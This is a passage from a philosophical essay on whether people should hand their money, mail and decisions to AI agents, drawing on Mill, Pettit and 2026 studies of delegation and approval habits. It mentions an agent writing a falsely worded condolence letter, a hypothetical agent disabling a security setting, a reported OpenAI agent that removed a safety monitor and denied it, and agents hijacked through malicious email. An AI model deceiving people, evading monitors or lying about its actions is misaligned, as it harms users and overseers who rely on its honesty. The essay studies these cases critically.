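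Ellerman's point about responsibility still applies to her. A person can transfer the use of a car or a shovel but not of herself, according to PBS's *The case for employee owned companies*. If the AI agent is a tool, as Desai and Riedl think American law should regard it, it cannot take over her responsibility, though its provider may share the blame.

The insurance renewal is a fairly easy case, because everything that matters about it can happen without Ruth's attention. The flat is covered, she owes the premium, and the insurer doesn't care who compared the prices. Her standing approval is enough to make the renewal hers, and if the new policy excludes floods, she is responsible because she chose not to check.

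The condolence letter that Ruth's agent wrote to Irene is different. It begins, "I have been thinking of you both all week," but Ruth does not know that Irene's husband is dead. Ruth is responsible for the letter because she set up the arrangement, and she might even be glad of it when she finds out, but the sentence is still false. Irene values a condolence letter largely because it shows that a friend thought of her, and nobody can think of Irene on Ruth's behalf. The idea that some things cannot pass from one person to another seems more convincing here than it does about employment.

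Ruth does not have to compose every word, however. People send cards with verses written by strangers, and the cards mean something because the sender heard the news and went out to buy one. If the AI agent had told Ruth about the death, offered her a draft and reminded her to post it, the letter would still have been hers.

Part of the problem is that the letter wrongs Irene, which the sender's approval cannot fix. A defender of the endorsement view could reply that Ruth, if she thought about it, would never approve of sending condolences unseen, so his theory still gives the right answer. That is probably true of Ruth, but some people find grief embarrassing and would happily approve, and the letter would mislead Irene just as much.

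The complaint about authorship therefore applies only to those delegated acts that are valuable because the total delegator attends to them herself, such as apologizing, writing thank-you letters and asking after someone's health. These acts make up much of what people would mind losing, even though they are a small share of anyone's correspondence.

### The provider's power over the user

A woman who wrote all her own letters could still be dominated, in Pettit's sense, if someone had the power to interfere with her at will. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, explains that for Pettit it isn't enough that nobody happens to be interfering with her. She needs protection that would hold even if other people came to want something different. Interference includes making an option harder or more expensive as well as removing it. But it covers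 only obstacles for which people are accountable, through intention or negligence, so nobody dominates Ruth if lightning knocks out a data center.

Pettit accused Mill of overlooking all this, but Beaumont shows that the charge was unfair. In *On Liberty*, Mill writes approvingly of patriots who wanted to limit a ruler's power whether or not he was abusing it, and Pettit has since accepted that Mill is concerned with domination in *The Subjection of Women*. Someone who accepts Mill's principles can therefore take the complaint seriously.

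Ruth can switch off the AI agent, so the company that provides it is more plausibly the one that dominates her. It can change the underlying model overnight, suspend her account, or alter how the agent ranks hotels and insurers. If it began to favor insurers that paid it a commission, Ruth would pay more for worse cover without knowing that anyone had interfered. The company may not intend to do this, but on Pettit's view its good intentions are not enough, because Ruth would be relying on them to last.

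My neighbor could slash my tires tonight, but he does not dominate me by this standard, because the police would come and he could not do it with impunity. To judge whether the provider dominates the user, we should likewise ask what would happen to the provider if it tried to harm the user.

Competition partly protects Ruth. If the provider doubles its price or loses her mail, she can go elsewhere, and the company knows this. The threat of leaving works against failures that users notice, but it works badly against a slight bias in the choice of insurer, especially when the user never reads the log. The Louisiana law shows that a person who can choose a master still has one, though the comparison is too harsh on the provider because Ruth is also free to do without an AI agent. Still, if every provider reserves the right to change its product at will, she will depend on the good behavior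 of whichever one she chooses.

Law can supply more of the protection that Pettit's kind of freedom requires, and he does not regard people as dominated merely because they live under legitimate democratic laws. Mill describes two ways earlier peoples restrained their kings. They won immunities that a king would do wrong to breach, and later they made the community's consent a condition of his more important acts. In roughly the same way, a legislature could forbid providers to take secret commissions and require the user's approval for large payments. The approval does little if Ruth taps "yes" without reading, but the ban could protect her even if she never checks anything, because a regulator could give an AI agent a thousand invented customers and see which insurers it picks.

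Encryption protects against a different abuse, the provider's misuse of private records. Koralus wants people to own their AI systems, with no unauthorized changes and with privacy that "does not depend on a trusted third party". If Ruth alone holds the key to her stored records, the provider can't read her letters or pass on a readable copy. But her agent has to unscramble her mail to answer it, and if it does so on the provider's computers, she is again relying on how the company has built them. Encryption also doesn't prevent a biased update, since a company that can't read her mail can still send her a model that prefers certain insurers. To remove that power, she would need to run the model on her own machine and decide for herself when to change it. This takes technical skill or a helper she would have to trust.

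The provider of an ordinary cloud service seems to have some dominating power over a total delegator, and law is the best remedy for it. Ruth's bank could also do her great harm, but few people would say that it dominates her, because regulators watch it closely and she has rights against it. An AI agent's provider can reach much more of her life, and the law on it is less settled. This is a good reason to restrain providers, but a weaker one for Ruth to do her own paperwork, particularly if she badly needs the help.

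### What delegation can add

All three complaints take as their baseline someone who was governing her life quite well before she delegated it, and many people are not. Koralus's dilemma is that people are overwhelmed without AI and steered with it. It rests on a distinction between agency, the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, and autonomy, which he understands as self-rule or the ownership of one's judgments. He calls agency without autonomy "empty" and autonomy without agency "impotent". People who go without AI's help may eventually lose faith in their ability to act, especially if they are competing with others who use it, while those who accept the help may end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life".

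The second half of that sentence is the main argument for delegation. Ruth may have decided entirely for herself to write a book about her mother, but if she spends every free evening disputing invoices, her self-rule does her little good because she has no time to write it.

Koralus's remedy is an AI system that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the important questions and then lets him reach his own answer. This would suit Ruth when she is wondering whether to take on a long novel, but it would be maddening when the gas bill is due. Koralus is writing about help with decisions, and much of what wears people down is the work that follows a decision, such as filling in forms and waiting on hold. An AI agent can take over that work without affecting Ruth's judgment.

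Delegation can also help people use legal rights that they rarely exercise in practice. Few people will spend three hours recovering $60, or appeal against a refused insurance claim in a language they read badly. An AI agent could do this for them. The rich have always had staff for such tasks, and a $20 subscription would give a rough equivalent to people who could never afford staff.

Delegation also saves Ruth time, which she could spend on the book about her mother. Mill wanted people to encourage each other in the "increased exercise of their higher faculties", and he would almost certainly prefer the book to bookkeeping. She might spend the evenings scrolling through her phone instead. That would be a pity, but the same is true of every labor-saving device, and Mill would leave the choice to her.

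The case for delegation is strongest for people who are ill, disabled or overwhelmed. Consider Daniel, another invented user, who has severe depression and six months of unopened letters in a drawer. Each one makes the next harder to open. He has the money for his rent but hasn't paid it, and he is about to lose his flat over a form. Telling him that choosing develops the faculties would be useless, because he isn't choosing anything. An AI agent that opens the letters, pays the rent and tells him the one thing he has to do himself this week takes away no practice that he would otherwise have had. It may also keep him in his home, where he has the best chance of recovering.

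Physical illness or disability can create the same need. A woman whose illness leaves her two good hours a day may now spend both dealing with the pharmacy and the insurer. A blind man may depend on his brother to read him his mail, and the brother decides what to mention. An AI agent would give him some privacy and free him from relying on his brother's discretion.

Beaumont explains that, for Pettit, illness limits what a person can do with her freedom but does not make her socially unfree, because nobody is to blame for it. When Daniel delegates, he removes a natural obstacle of this kind and accepts some exposure to a company's power. That can be a very good exchange, especially if he would otherwise depend on a relative who has the same power over him and keeps no log.

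The Cosmos Institute essay raises a serious objection to this hopeful view. It predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation will use such systems as tools, while those without such habits will hand over their judgment altogether. The people who most need an AI agent may then be the ones it harms most. Daniel needs it because he cannot face his letters, and for the same reason he is unlikely to notice if it goes wrong. The essay also describes how a system's picture of what a person wants can gradually change what she wants, while she feels she is becoming more sensible. This is plausible, but the essay's evidence is thin. The studies it cites measured outcomes such as students' exam results and programmers' speed, not what people wanted from life.

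Even Daniel can get most of the benefit by handing over the work while keeping control of his aims and friendships. The AI agent can pay the rent so that he keeps his flat, and he can still decide what to say to his sister. If she writes while he is too ill to answer, the agent can, with his permission, reply in its own name instead of impersonating him, and tell her that he is unwell and will write when he can.

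## What users hand over and what they come to regret

Ruth and Daniel are invented, so their cases can't show whether real people come near total delegation, or whether those who do are later glad of it. The evidence about real people comes from surveys, laboratory studies and companies' usage records. None of it follows anyone who handed over nearly everything and lived that way for years, so we have to infer an answer from people who handed over less.

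### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote five scenarios for each of nine areas of life and showed every respondent one scenario per area, picked at random, which produced 2,601 judgments. Their main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The answers ranged from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (scored 4).

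| Area of life | Average answer (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People chose full automation ("the entire amount") in 15.0% of the judgments and "none" in 16.0%. They chose full automation most often for communication (25.3%), followed by travel (21.1%). People were divided on personal finance, which had the third-highest share of "the entire amount" and the second-highest share of "none". For mental health, nearly a third of the answers were "none".

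The result for communication is in slight tension with the idea that people would mind no longer writing their own condolences and apologies. But part of that result probably reflects routine tasks such as translation, which respondents were especially willing to hand over.

Averages over single tasks can't tell us how many people would delegate everything. Someone who wants an AI agent to book her whole trip may not want it to have access to her bank account. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 64 students at Virginia Tech, most of them in computer science, how much control they liked to keep when they delegated to automated systems. Only 6%, or about four people, preferred full delegation. Most wanted to share control or to do most of the work themselves.

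Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the AI agent, on a five-point scale, went with almost half a point more on the automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it, by about 0.08 points for each point of worry. Worry about privacy made no difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

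These are correlations, and people who already like delegating may report more trust. But if trust drives delegation, people will hand over more as the products improve, even if they haven't thought about what they are giving up. The small effect of fulfillment is discouraging for anyone who shares Mill's hope that people will keep making their own choices because choosing is good for them.

All the tasks were imaginary, so nobody had to live with the results. Not everyone seems to have taken the questions about money seriously, since one respondent offered $200,000 for a single service. The respondents were also keen on AI. About 62% had a positive view of it, and more than half used chatbots at least daily. A 2025 Pew survey cited in the paper found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, so Americans in general would probably hand over less than these respondents.

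### Whether people want to keep checking

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work independently but the user stays involved, supervises it or has the final say. They base this partly on answers to an open question about how the AI system should do the task. One respondent, for example, wanted it to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But they found that only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Nearly half asked the AI system to carry out the task itself.

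The low figure is less damaging than it looks because people were not asked whether they would check the work, and those who describe what they want don't usually add that they may reject the result. In two-thirds of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, which suggests that they would still take part.

Still, someone can want to do part of a task herself without wanting to check the rest. A man who asks for recipe suggestions and then cooks the dinner hasn't told us whether he would review the grocery order. So the survey gives good evidence that people mostly don't want to hand over whole tasks, but rather weak evidence that they would review what they do hand over. To learn whether people are likely to end up in Ruth's reviewed arrangement or her unreviewed one, we need to know what they do with a real AI agent.

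### How much users actually check

The best records come from programmers, who were early users of AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably for harmless steps, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads them. But when the agent presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often.

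Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had some interest in showing that people approve by reflex. The change also means many users will review less without having chosen to.

Users also grant more freedom with practice. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something looks unusual. They have partly replaced approving each step with monitoring the work, which is still a form of review. But the study's longest sessions lasted somewhat over forty minutes, and monitoring an agent for two years would be much harder.

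For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Two-fifths said they let an AI agent run with little monitoring, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and "after that, I stopped caring".

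Almost 59% of the same people said they would never give an AI agent access to email or other personal information, which Ruth hands over on the first day. This suggests that total delegation is unpopular even among people who use AI agents all the time. But a coding assistant seldom needs anyone's email, so some of these people might answer differently about Muse.

Programmers may not be representative of other users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated day on which an AI agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. A second had an automated reviewer. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things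 and reading private information.

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which looks like a strong wish to stay in charge, but they usually said yes when the AI agent asked. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this group (148) went through, 133 of them with the participant's approval. The group blocked fewer overreaching actions than the people who set no rules and judged each action as it came.

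Since the money and the inbox were imaginary, some participants may not have minded the extra actions. But the experiment suggests that the survey and the usage records are compatible, because people can sincerely want final approval and still hardly ever use it to say no.

Some users lose files as a result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, known as "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is, but they do show that approval requests are little help if users can't understand them.

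### An email to a professor

Pochampally and colleagues chose 20 computer science undergraduates from their 64 students to try OpenClaw in a controlled setting, with made-up documents and a test email account. Each student used it for five tasks: finding a tuition deadline, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing three internships, planning a schedule, and checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated OpenClaw on several scales from 1 to 5.

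Average trust fell to 3.10 for the email task, compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks, and students' wish to be asked first rose to 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing anyone a draft, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. High stakes alone did not have the same effect. The assignment check was meant to be the most serious task, but students could look at OpenClaw's answer before they acted on it, and they trusted it nearly as much as they did on the easy tasks.

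The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret". A user who feels it accepts that the AI agent did the work competently but wishes it had not acted without her approval. On their account, the students objected more to agents acting without permission than to agents making mistakes.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the name suggests. The email also got the lowest score for success, 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30, so some students may have just disliked what OpenClaw wrote. The email came from a test account, so nothing bad followed. The researchers inferred regret from comments about what had seemed confusing or risky, and did not ask the students later whether they wished they had done the task themselves. With 20 students from one department, the study can identify a reaction but can't measure how common it is.

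"Unauthorized" is also an odd word here, since the task was to have the email sent. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought a person should have reviewed it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

This student's complaint is probably the study's most useful result for thinking about total delegation. The student agreed to have messages sent before there was anything to read, then objected after seeing what the agreement covered. When Ruth tells her AI agent to answer people and use its own judgment, she likewise agrees to thousands of messages that haven't been written yet. Mill trusted a judgment made in advance less than one based on experience, and experience seems to have changed the student's judgment within a few minutes.

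None of the 20 students ruled out using OpenClaw again. Nine would keep it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones.

### Failures that people forgive or never notice

Mittal and colleagues found a similar tolerance among 73 people who often delegate to AI agents. They first sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, all about how an agent behaved rather than whether it was capable of the task. Overstepping the user's authority, such as working on things outside the task or taking a serious step without asking, made up 15.7%. Wasting time and money or stopping too early made up 29.0%, and ignoring instructions or an agreed plan made up 26.8%. Delegation regret therefore seems to be only one of several common complaints, at least among the programmers who post in these forums.

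The researchers then showed each participant five kinds of failure, with an example of each. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than people who had only imagined it did, and they were more willing to go on delegating.

This looks like the kind of evidence Mill wanted, because these people know what can go wrong and carry on anyway. But the study recruited only frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on AI agents after losing a month's work.

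Two other results suggest that people's satisfaction may be poorly informed. Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. They also remembered little without help. Only about half described a specific failure when first asked for an example. Later, 13 of the 16 people who read about an AI agent flattering its user or apologizing too much said this had happened to them, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

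People easily forgive flattery, and may forget it, because it does them little harm. But they may also fail to regret more serious problems. If Ruth's AI agent disabled a security setting to finish a job, she would probably not regret delegating to it, because she would not know it had done so. A low rate of regret is therefore weak evidence that a delegation is going well.

### People who let a chatbot decide

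The largest study looks at people who hand over their decisions, which they may do without any AI agent at all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They were looking for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really theirs, or with actions that did not fit their values. They call the last of these risks "action distortion potential" and grade it on four levels:

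- **None:** Claude helps the user clarify her goals, or assists only with technical or low-stakes tasks.
- **Mild:** The user asks for advice, and sometimes for direction on minor decisions, but keeps authority.
- **Moderate:** The user regularly delegates significant decisions, though only isolated ones.
- **Severe:** The user outsources many decisions and actions across different areas of life.

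The severe level is the closest thing to total delegation in these studies, and it was rare, appearing in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level for one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

These are rates per conversation, and the rate per person could be quite different. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so a man who asked Claude about his job on Monday, his marriage on Wednesday and his savings on Friday might appear as three people with one modest question each. The study also covers a chatbot, which leaves the user to send the message or make the payment, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI agent does those things for months.

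Some users asked Claude for permission to do ordinary things, using phrases such as "can I", "may I" and "tell me what to do". A few called it "Master". Some of this was role-play, but other users seem to have been in real difficulty, including some who consulted Claude before almost everything they did and asked whether to shower or eat first.

While Ruth hands over the work and keeps the goals, at least in outline, these users do everything themselves but let Claude tell them what to do. That puts them closer than Ruth to Mill's slave. Unlike the slave, they can stop using Claude, though some were distressed at the thought of losing access.

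The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500, that a user had actually acted against her own values. Typically, she had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached her through, and came back upset. Users said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The true rate is probably higher, since the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, and many people would not. But people also send messages to former partners without any help from AI and then regret sending them, and the study has no comparison group to show whether Claude made this more common. People can also feel no regret when something has gone badly wrong. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged still held those beliefs and did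 not regret acting on them.

### What the approval ratings mean

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users may give their ratings too early. A woman who asks what to write to her former boyfriend gets a confident, well-phrased message and approves of it on the spot. She finds out only later, after she has rated it, whether sending it was wise. If companies train their models on such ratings, they may teach them to take over decisions that people will later wish they had made themselves. Conversations in which users had evidently acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs up than average, which fits this explanation. But this evidence is partly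 circular, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify those conversations.

Alternatively, many people may really want to defer. Making decisions is tiring, and someone who is relieved to hand them over today may be just as relieved in a year. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't always harmful and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, as the monk does. If the wish to defer is real and lasting, the high ratings accurately reflect it, and Mill would leave these people alone as long as they could stop deferring.

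The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they come only from users who chose to give one, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody saw a less directive answer for comparison. Each explanation is probably true of some decisions. Regret over a message to a former partner comes quickly, and the study contains real examples. A person who lets Claude choose between two decent dishwashers may never have reason to wish she had chosen for herself.

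A better test would be to go back to the same people months later, show them what had happened as a result, and ask whether they would have wanted it. Ruth, in the unreviewed arrangement, would read through two years of the log. She would probably approve nearly all the payments, object to some of the refusals sent to her cousin, and be horrified by the letter to Irene.

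## Whether an AI agent should refuse open-ended authority

When Ruth tells her AI agent to use its own judgment and carry on until further notice, the agent could refuse the job or accept only part of it. An agent that declined to write personal letters in her name would have spared her the one to Irene. Some critics would want it to decline much more. Mill's argument about the slavery contract bears on this less directly than it may seem, because he wrote about what courts and neighbors should do after a man has sold himself and said little about whether anyone should buy him.

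### Forbidding, declining to enforce and declining the job

A legislature could forbid Ruth to delegate her whole life and fine her if she did. A judge or a provider could let her do it but decline to hold her to it if she changed her mind. Or the AI agent could refuse the authority. Ruth would then have broken no rule and would be bound to nothing, but she wouldn't get what she asked for.

Mill's exception directly supports declining to enforce the arrangement, but not forbidding it, since he proposed no penalty for the man who sells himself. The exception matters only in the locked arrangement, because Ruth can leave the reviewed and unreviewed ones whenever she likes, which leaves nothing to enforce. In the locked arrangement, the AI agent can keep her out without a court's help, so it enforces the arrangement as well as managing her affairs. For this agent, declining to enforce means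 giving Ruth her passwords when she asks for them in October.

To conclude from this that the agent should refuse in March, we need a further premise. For the lock, the premise is one most people would accept, that nobody should agree to do something that he ought not to do when the time comes. An AI agent that is going to return the accounts in October should also say so in March, because otherwise Ruth will rely on a lock that doesn't exist. She might move her savings into riskier investments because she thinks she can no longer sell them in a panic.

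For total delegation without a lock, the premise would have to be much stronger, something like "it is wrong to help a person stop running her own life, even though she is entitled to stop and could start again tomorrow." Mill doesn't supply that premise. In *On Liberty* he does leave other people free to keep their distance, listing "avoidance" alongside advice, instruction and persuasion as an acceptable response to conduct that concerns only the person himself. A bookkeeper who thinks Ruth is making a mistake may therefore refuse to work for her, but being free to refuse doesn't give him a reason to. He has this freedom because he would be committing his own working life. With an AI agent, the corresponding freedom belongs to the provider, which can decide what to sell.

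A provider's refusal restricts Ruth less than a legal ban only as long as another provider is willing to accept the authority she wants to delegate. Mill objected to the Maine Law, which banned the sale of alcohol, and to China's ban on importing opium because they infringed on the buyers' liberty. If the law required every AI agent to turn Ruth down, she would be no freer to delegate than if it forbade her to do so, and the same objection would apply.

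### Reasons to refuse

Suppose Ruth had asked her cousin to take over her money and mail for good, tell her nothing, and ignore her if she ever objected. The cousin might accept that Ruth was entitled to ask and still refuse to take part in her subordination, whatever Ruth thought of it. Refusing seems right when it comes to keeping Ruth uninformed and ignoring her objections. The case for refusing to pay her bills for the next thirty years is less convincing, because there the cousin would be doing her a favor and Ruth would still be in charge. Even if software can't be complicit in anything, the company that built it can.

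The provider also has a financial interest in Ruth's dependence, since a company that charges by the month gains when its customers can no longer manage without it. Mill took up a similar problem when he asked whether people should be free to encourage whatever others are free to do. He thought they generally should, because people who may act as they please must also be free to consult each other. He found the question doubtful only when the adviser makes a living from the advice. He wrote that society must tolerate gambling, for example, but asked whether a person should be free "to keep a gambling-house."

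Mill gives arguments for and against tolerating people who keep gambling houses. On one side, if an act is permissible, earning a living from it can't make it a crime. On the other, the state may fairly try to exclude the influence of people who "cannot possibly be impartial", so that everyone chooses, wisely or foolishly, "on their own prompting". He sees considerable force in the second argument, but won't decide whether it justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. He is firmer about people who sell drink. He thinks the state can't ban them, because their goods have legitimate uses, but that their interest in encouraging drunkenness is "a real evil" and justifies "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees".

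A provider of AI agents is more like a publican than the keeper of a gambling house, since most of what it sells is useful and only some customers use it too much. Mill would presumably let the law demand guarantees from the provider, such as a working way to leave and records that departing users can take with them. He would also allow compulsory warnings, because he thought that making a seller label a poison takes no liberty from the buyer, who "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. But he would oppose making AI agents expensive or tedious for everybody to discourage a few. He rejected taxes designed to reduce drinking. He also rejected limits on the number of beer houses, which he thought treated workers as children.

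The AI agent therefore has a reason not to ask for more authority than the user has offered. If Ruth writes "please deal with everything", the idea is hers, but if the agent suggests after a good month that she stop checking its emails, the suggestion comes from a product whose maker profits when she agrees. A provider could allow its agent to accept broad authority but train it never to seek it. The "Always allow" button in some of ChatGPT's approval prompts is a borderline case, because it offers the user a wider permission just when the question is most likely to annoy her.

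An AI agent also has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with Ruth's own good. Computer security engineers follow a principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. An agent with every password can do more damage if it makes a mistake, if a criminal takes control of it through a malicious email, or if it pursues some aim of its own. The last has already happened. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Millions of people may also rely on the same model, so a single flaw could harm many of them at once, along with clients and banks that never delegated anything. Mill's liberty principle allows society to prevent such harm to others.

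The principle needs care in total delegation, because the job is "everything" and an AI agent could argue that it therefore needs access to everything. Access should be decided separately for each task. Paying the gas bill requires access to one account, up to a limit. Selling investments might come up twice a year, and the agent could ask for permission then. Nothing Ruth wants done requires her recovery codes, so the agent should decline them even if it has no view about her freedom. This is probably the most solid reason for refusal, and it calls for much less than turning down the job.

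### Reasons to accept

Ruth is a competent adult who has asked for a service that harms nobody. If the AI agent refuses on the grounds that she ought to run her own life, it acts on a view of her good that she doesn't share. She can go elsewhere, so the refusal isn't compulsion and isn't quite what Mill prohibited. But only a few companies make the leading AI agents. The cousin who refuses knows Ruth, while a rule that one of these companies trains into its model affects millions of people whom nobody there has met.

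Refusal would be hardest on people who need the help most. If Daniel's AI agent won't open his letters until he shows that he has considered the consequences, the letters will stay in the drawer. A woman with two good hours a day would spend one of them approving her agent's actions. A provider could exempt people who are ill, but they would then have to prove their illness to a company to get help.

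It would also be hard to decide when to refuse. A rule against total delegation would apply to Ruth, who asked for it in one sentence, but not to a user who reached the same position by connecting one account a month and tapping "Always allow" each time. M.G. Siegler, who gradually stopped checking his inbox, never made a request that an AI agent could have refused.

An AI agent isn't justified in accepting open-ended authority just because another agent would, any more than a locksmith is justified in helping a burglar because another locksmith would. The likelihood that another agent would accept still deserves some weight, because Ruth might replace an agent that keeps an audit trail with an open-source one that keeps none, and be worse off. Most users probably wouldn't go to that trouble, though. The effort of switching would also give Ruth time to reconsider the lock, which she set up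 in an afternoon and might have decided against by the weekend.

The refusing agent would also have to avoid setting up a more compliant agent for her, since that would defeat its refusal. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a roughly similar requirement in OpenAI's latest rules, under which its models should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly.

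These reasons count heavily against refusing Ruth's whole request but hardly at all against refusing the lock, because neither Daniel nor the woman with two good hours needs an AI agent that will ignore them.

### Odysseus, advance directives and the March instruction

Ruth could still defend the lock. In March, she might tell the AI agent that sensible people bind themselves when they know their own weaknesses, and that it is insulting to respect the judgment she may have in October over her judgment now. She also has evidence of her weakness, since she has twice sold her investments in a panic.

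Medicine has a version of this idea in the psychiatric advance directive, a document in which someone with a mental illness sets out, while well, how doctors should treat him if he loses the capacity to decide. A man with bipolar disorder may know that his manias start with sleepless nights and lead him to spend all his money. He can name his preferred hospital, the drugs he will accept and a friend for the doctors to call. Some laws, including the Dutch one, also let him authorize treatment that he expects to refuse when he is ill. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the Latin name for Odysseus.

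| | Odysseus at the mast | The self-binding directive | Ruth's March instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Sailing past one island | Treatment of one illness | Nearly all her money, mail and time |
| The impairment it guards against | The Sirens' song | A manic episode | "A bad week" |
| What shows that the impairment has come | The ship is within earshot | A clinical assessment | Any request to withdraw |
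| When it ends | Once the ship has passed | When the episode is over | Never |

Odysseus and the patient each bound themselves for a narrow purpose and a limited time, against an impairment they had good reason to foresee. Ruth's instruction has no narrow purpose or time limit, and the impairment it is meant to guard against is vague.

The worst feature of her instruction is that it requires the AI agent to treat even her calm, carefully reasoned request in October as a symptom. The patient, by contrast, can go home once he recovers and shows the doctors that he has. She could not get her accounts back whatever she said and whatever her state of mind.

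It would be better to choose a trigger that doesn't depend on Ruth's state of mind. If the AI agent had to judge whether she was calm, she could learn to sound calm while panicking. The agent would also be assessing its owner's sanity before obeying her, which is the kind of power that made the lock worrying.

Her real problem is that she sells when markets fall. She could ask the AI agent to wait fourteen days before carrying out any order to sell if the stock market has dropped by more than 10% in a month. She would keep her passwords, and the arrangement would expire automatically after twelve months. This is a weak restraint, since she could sell the investments herself through her broker's website, but a delay may be all she needs. If she wants a firmer restraint, she can put part of her savings in an account that requires ninety days' notice for withdrawals. A regulated bank would then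 enforce the delay, and only on the money in that account. An AI agent can ethically help with either plan.

### Refusing three clauses

An AI agent could therefore take on nearly all the work Ruth wants done and decline only three terms: that she can never withdraw, that it will not report to her, and that its authority has no end.

Almost nobody loses anything if the agent declines the first term. Declining it also fits the law, under which a human representative's authority usually ends when the person who granted it withdraws it.

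Reports matter because Ruth's decision to stay is evidence, in Mill's sense, only if she could find out how things are going. A record would also help a new AI agent or a relative take over. Daniel may be no more able to face a weekly report than he was to face his letters, but the agent can keep an honest record without making him read it, and interrupt him only for things that can't wait, such as a threatened eviction. It should refuse an instruction to keep no record, or to stay silent even about the eviction.

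An end date can be useful even if it is a long way off. If the authority lapsed after a year, Ruth would only have to decide once a year whether to renew it.

Unlike refusing the whole authority, this lets Ruth keep her evenings and Daniel keep his flat. It also leaves her free to continue the arrangement without ever opening the record or using her right to withdraw. Critics who worry that she isn't using her judgment will think this is far too little. But Mill's exception can't justify much more, because it concerns someone who can't undo their choice. Anyone who wants Ruth to take more interest in her own affairs has to persuade her, and the AI agent is well placed to try. It could tell her, once and plainly, that she hasn't looked at the record for six months.

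None of the three refusals would have prevented the letter to Irene. The AI agent should have refused to write it because it deceived Irene, and Ruth's freedom to run her own life doesn't include a right to have her friends deceived.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin reports, with firm limits only where people need protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Taken literally, that might count against serving Ruth in the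 unreviewed arrangement, because her ability to act for herself is probably declining there.

Other parts of the Spec, however, favor deferring to the user. OpenAI warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them be idiots. This is close to Mill's view of the man on the risky bridge, and it makes a flat refusal of total delegation hard to justify under OpenAI's rules.

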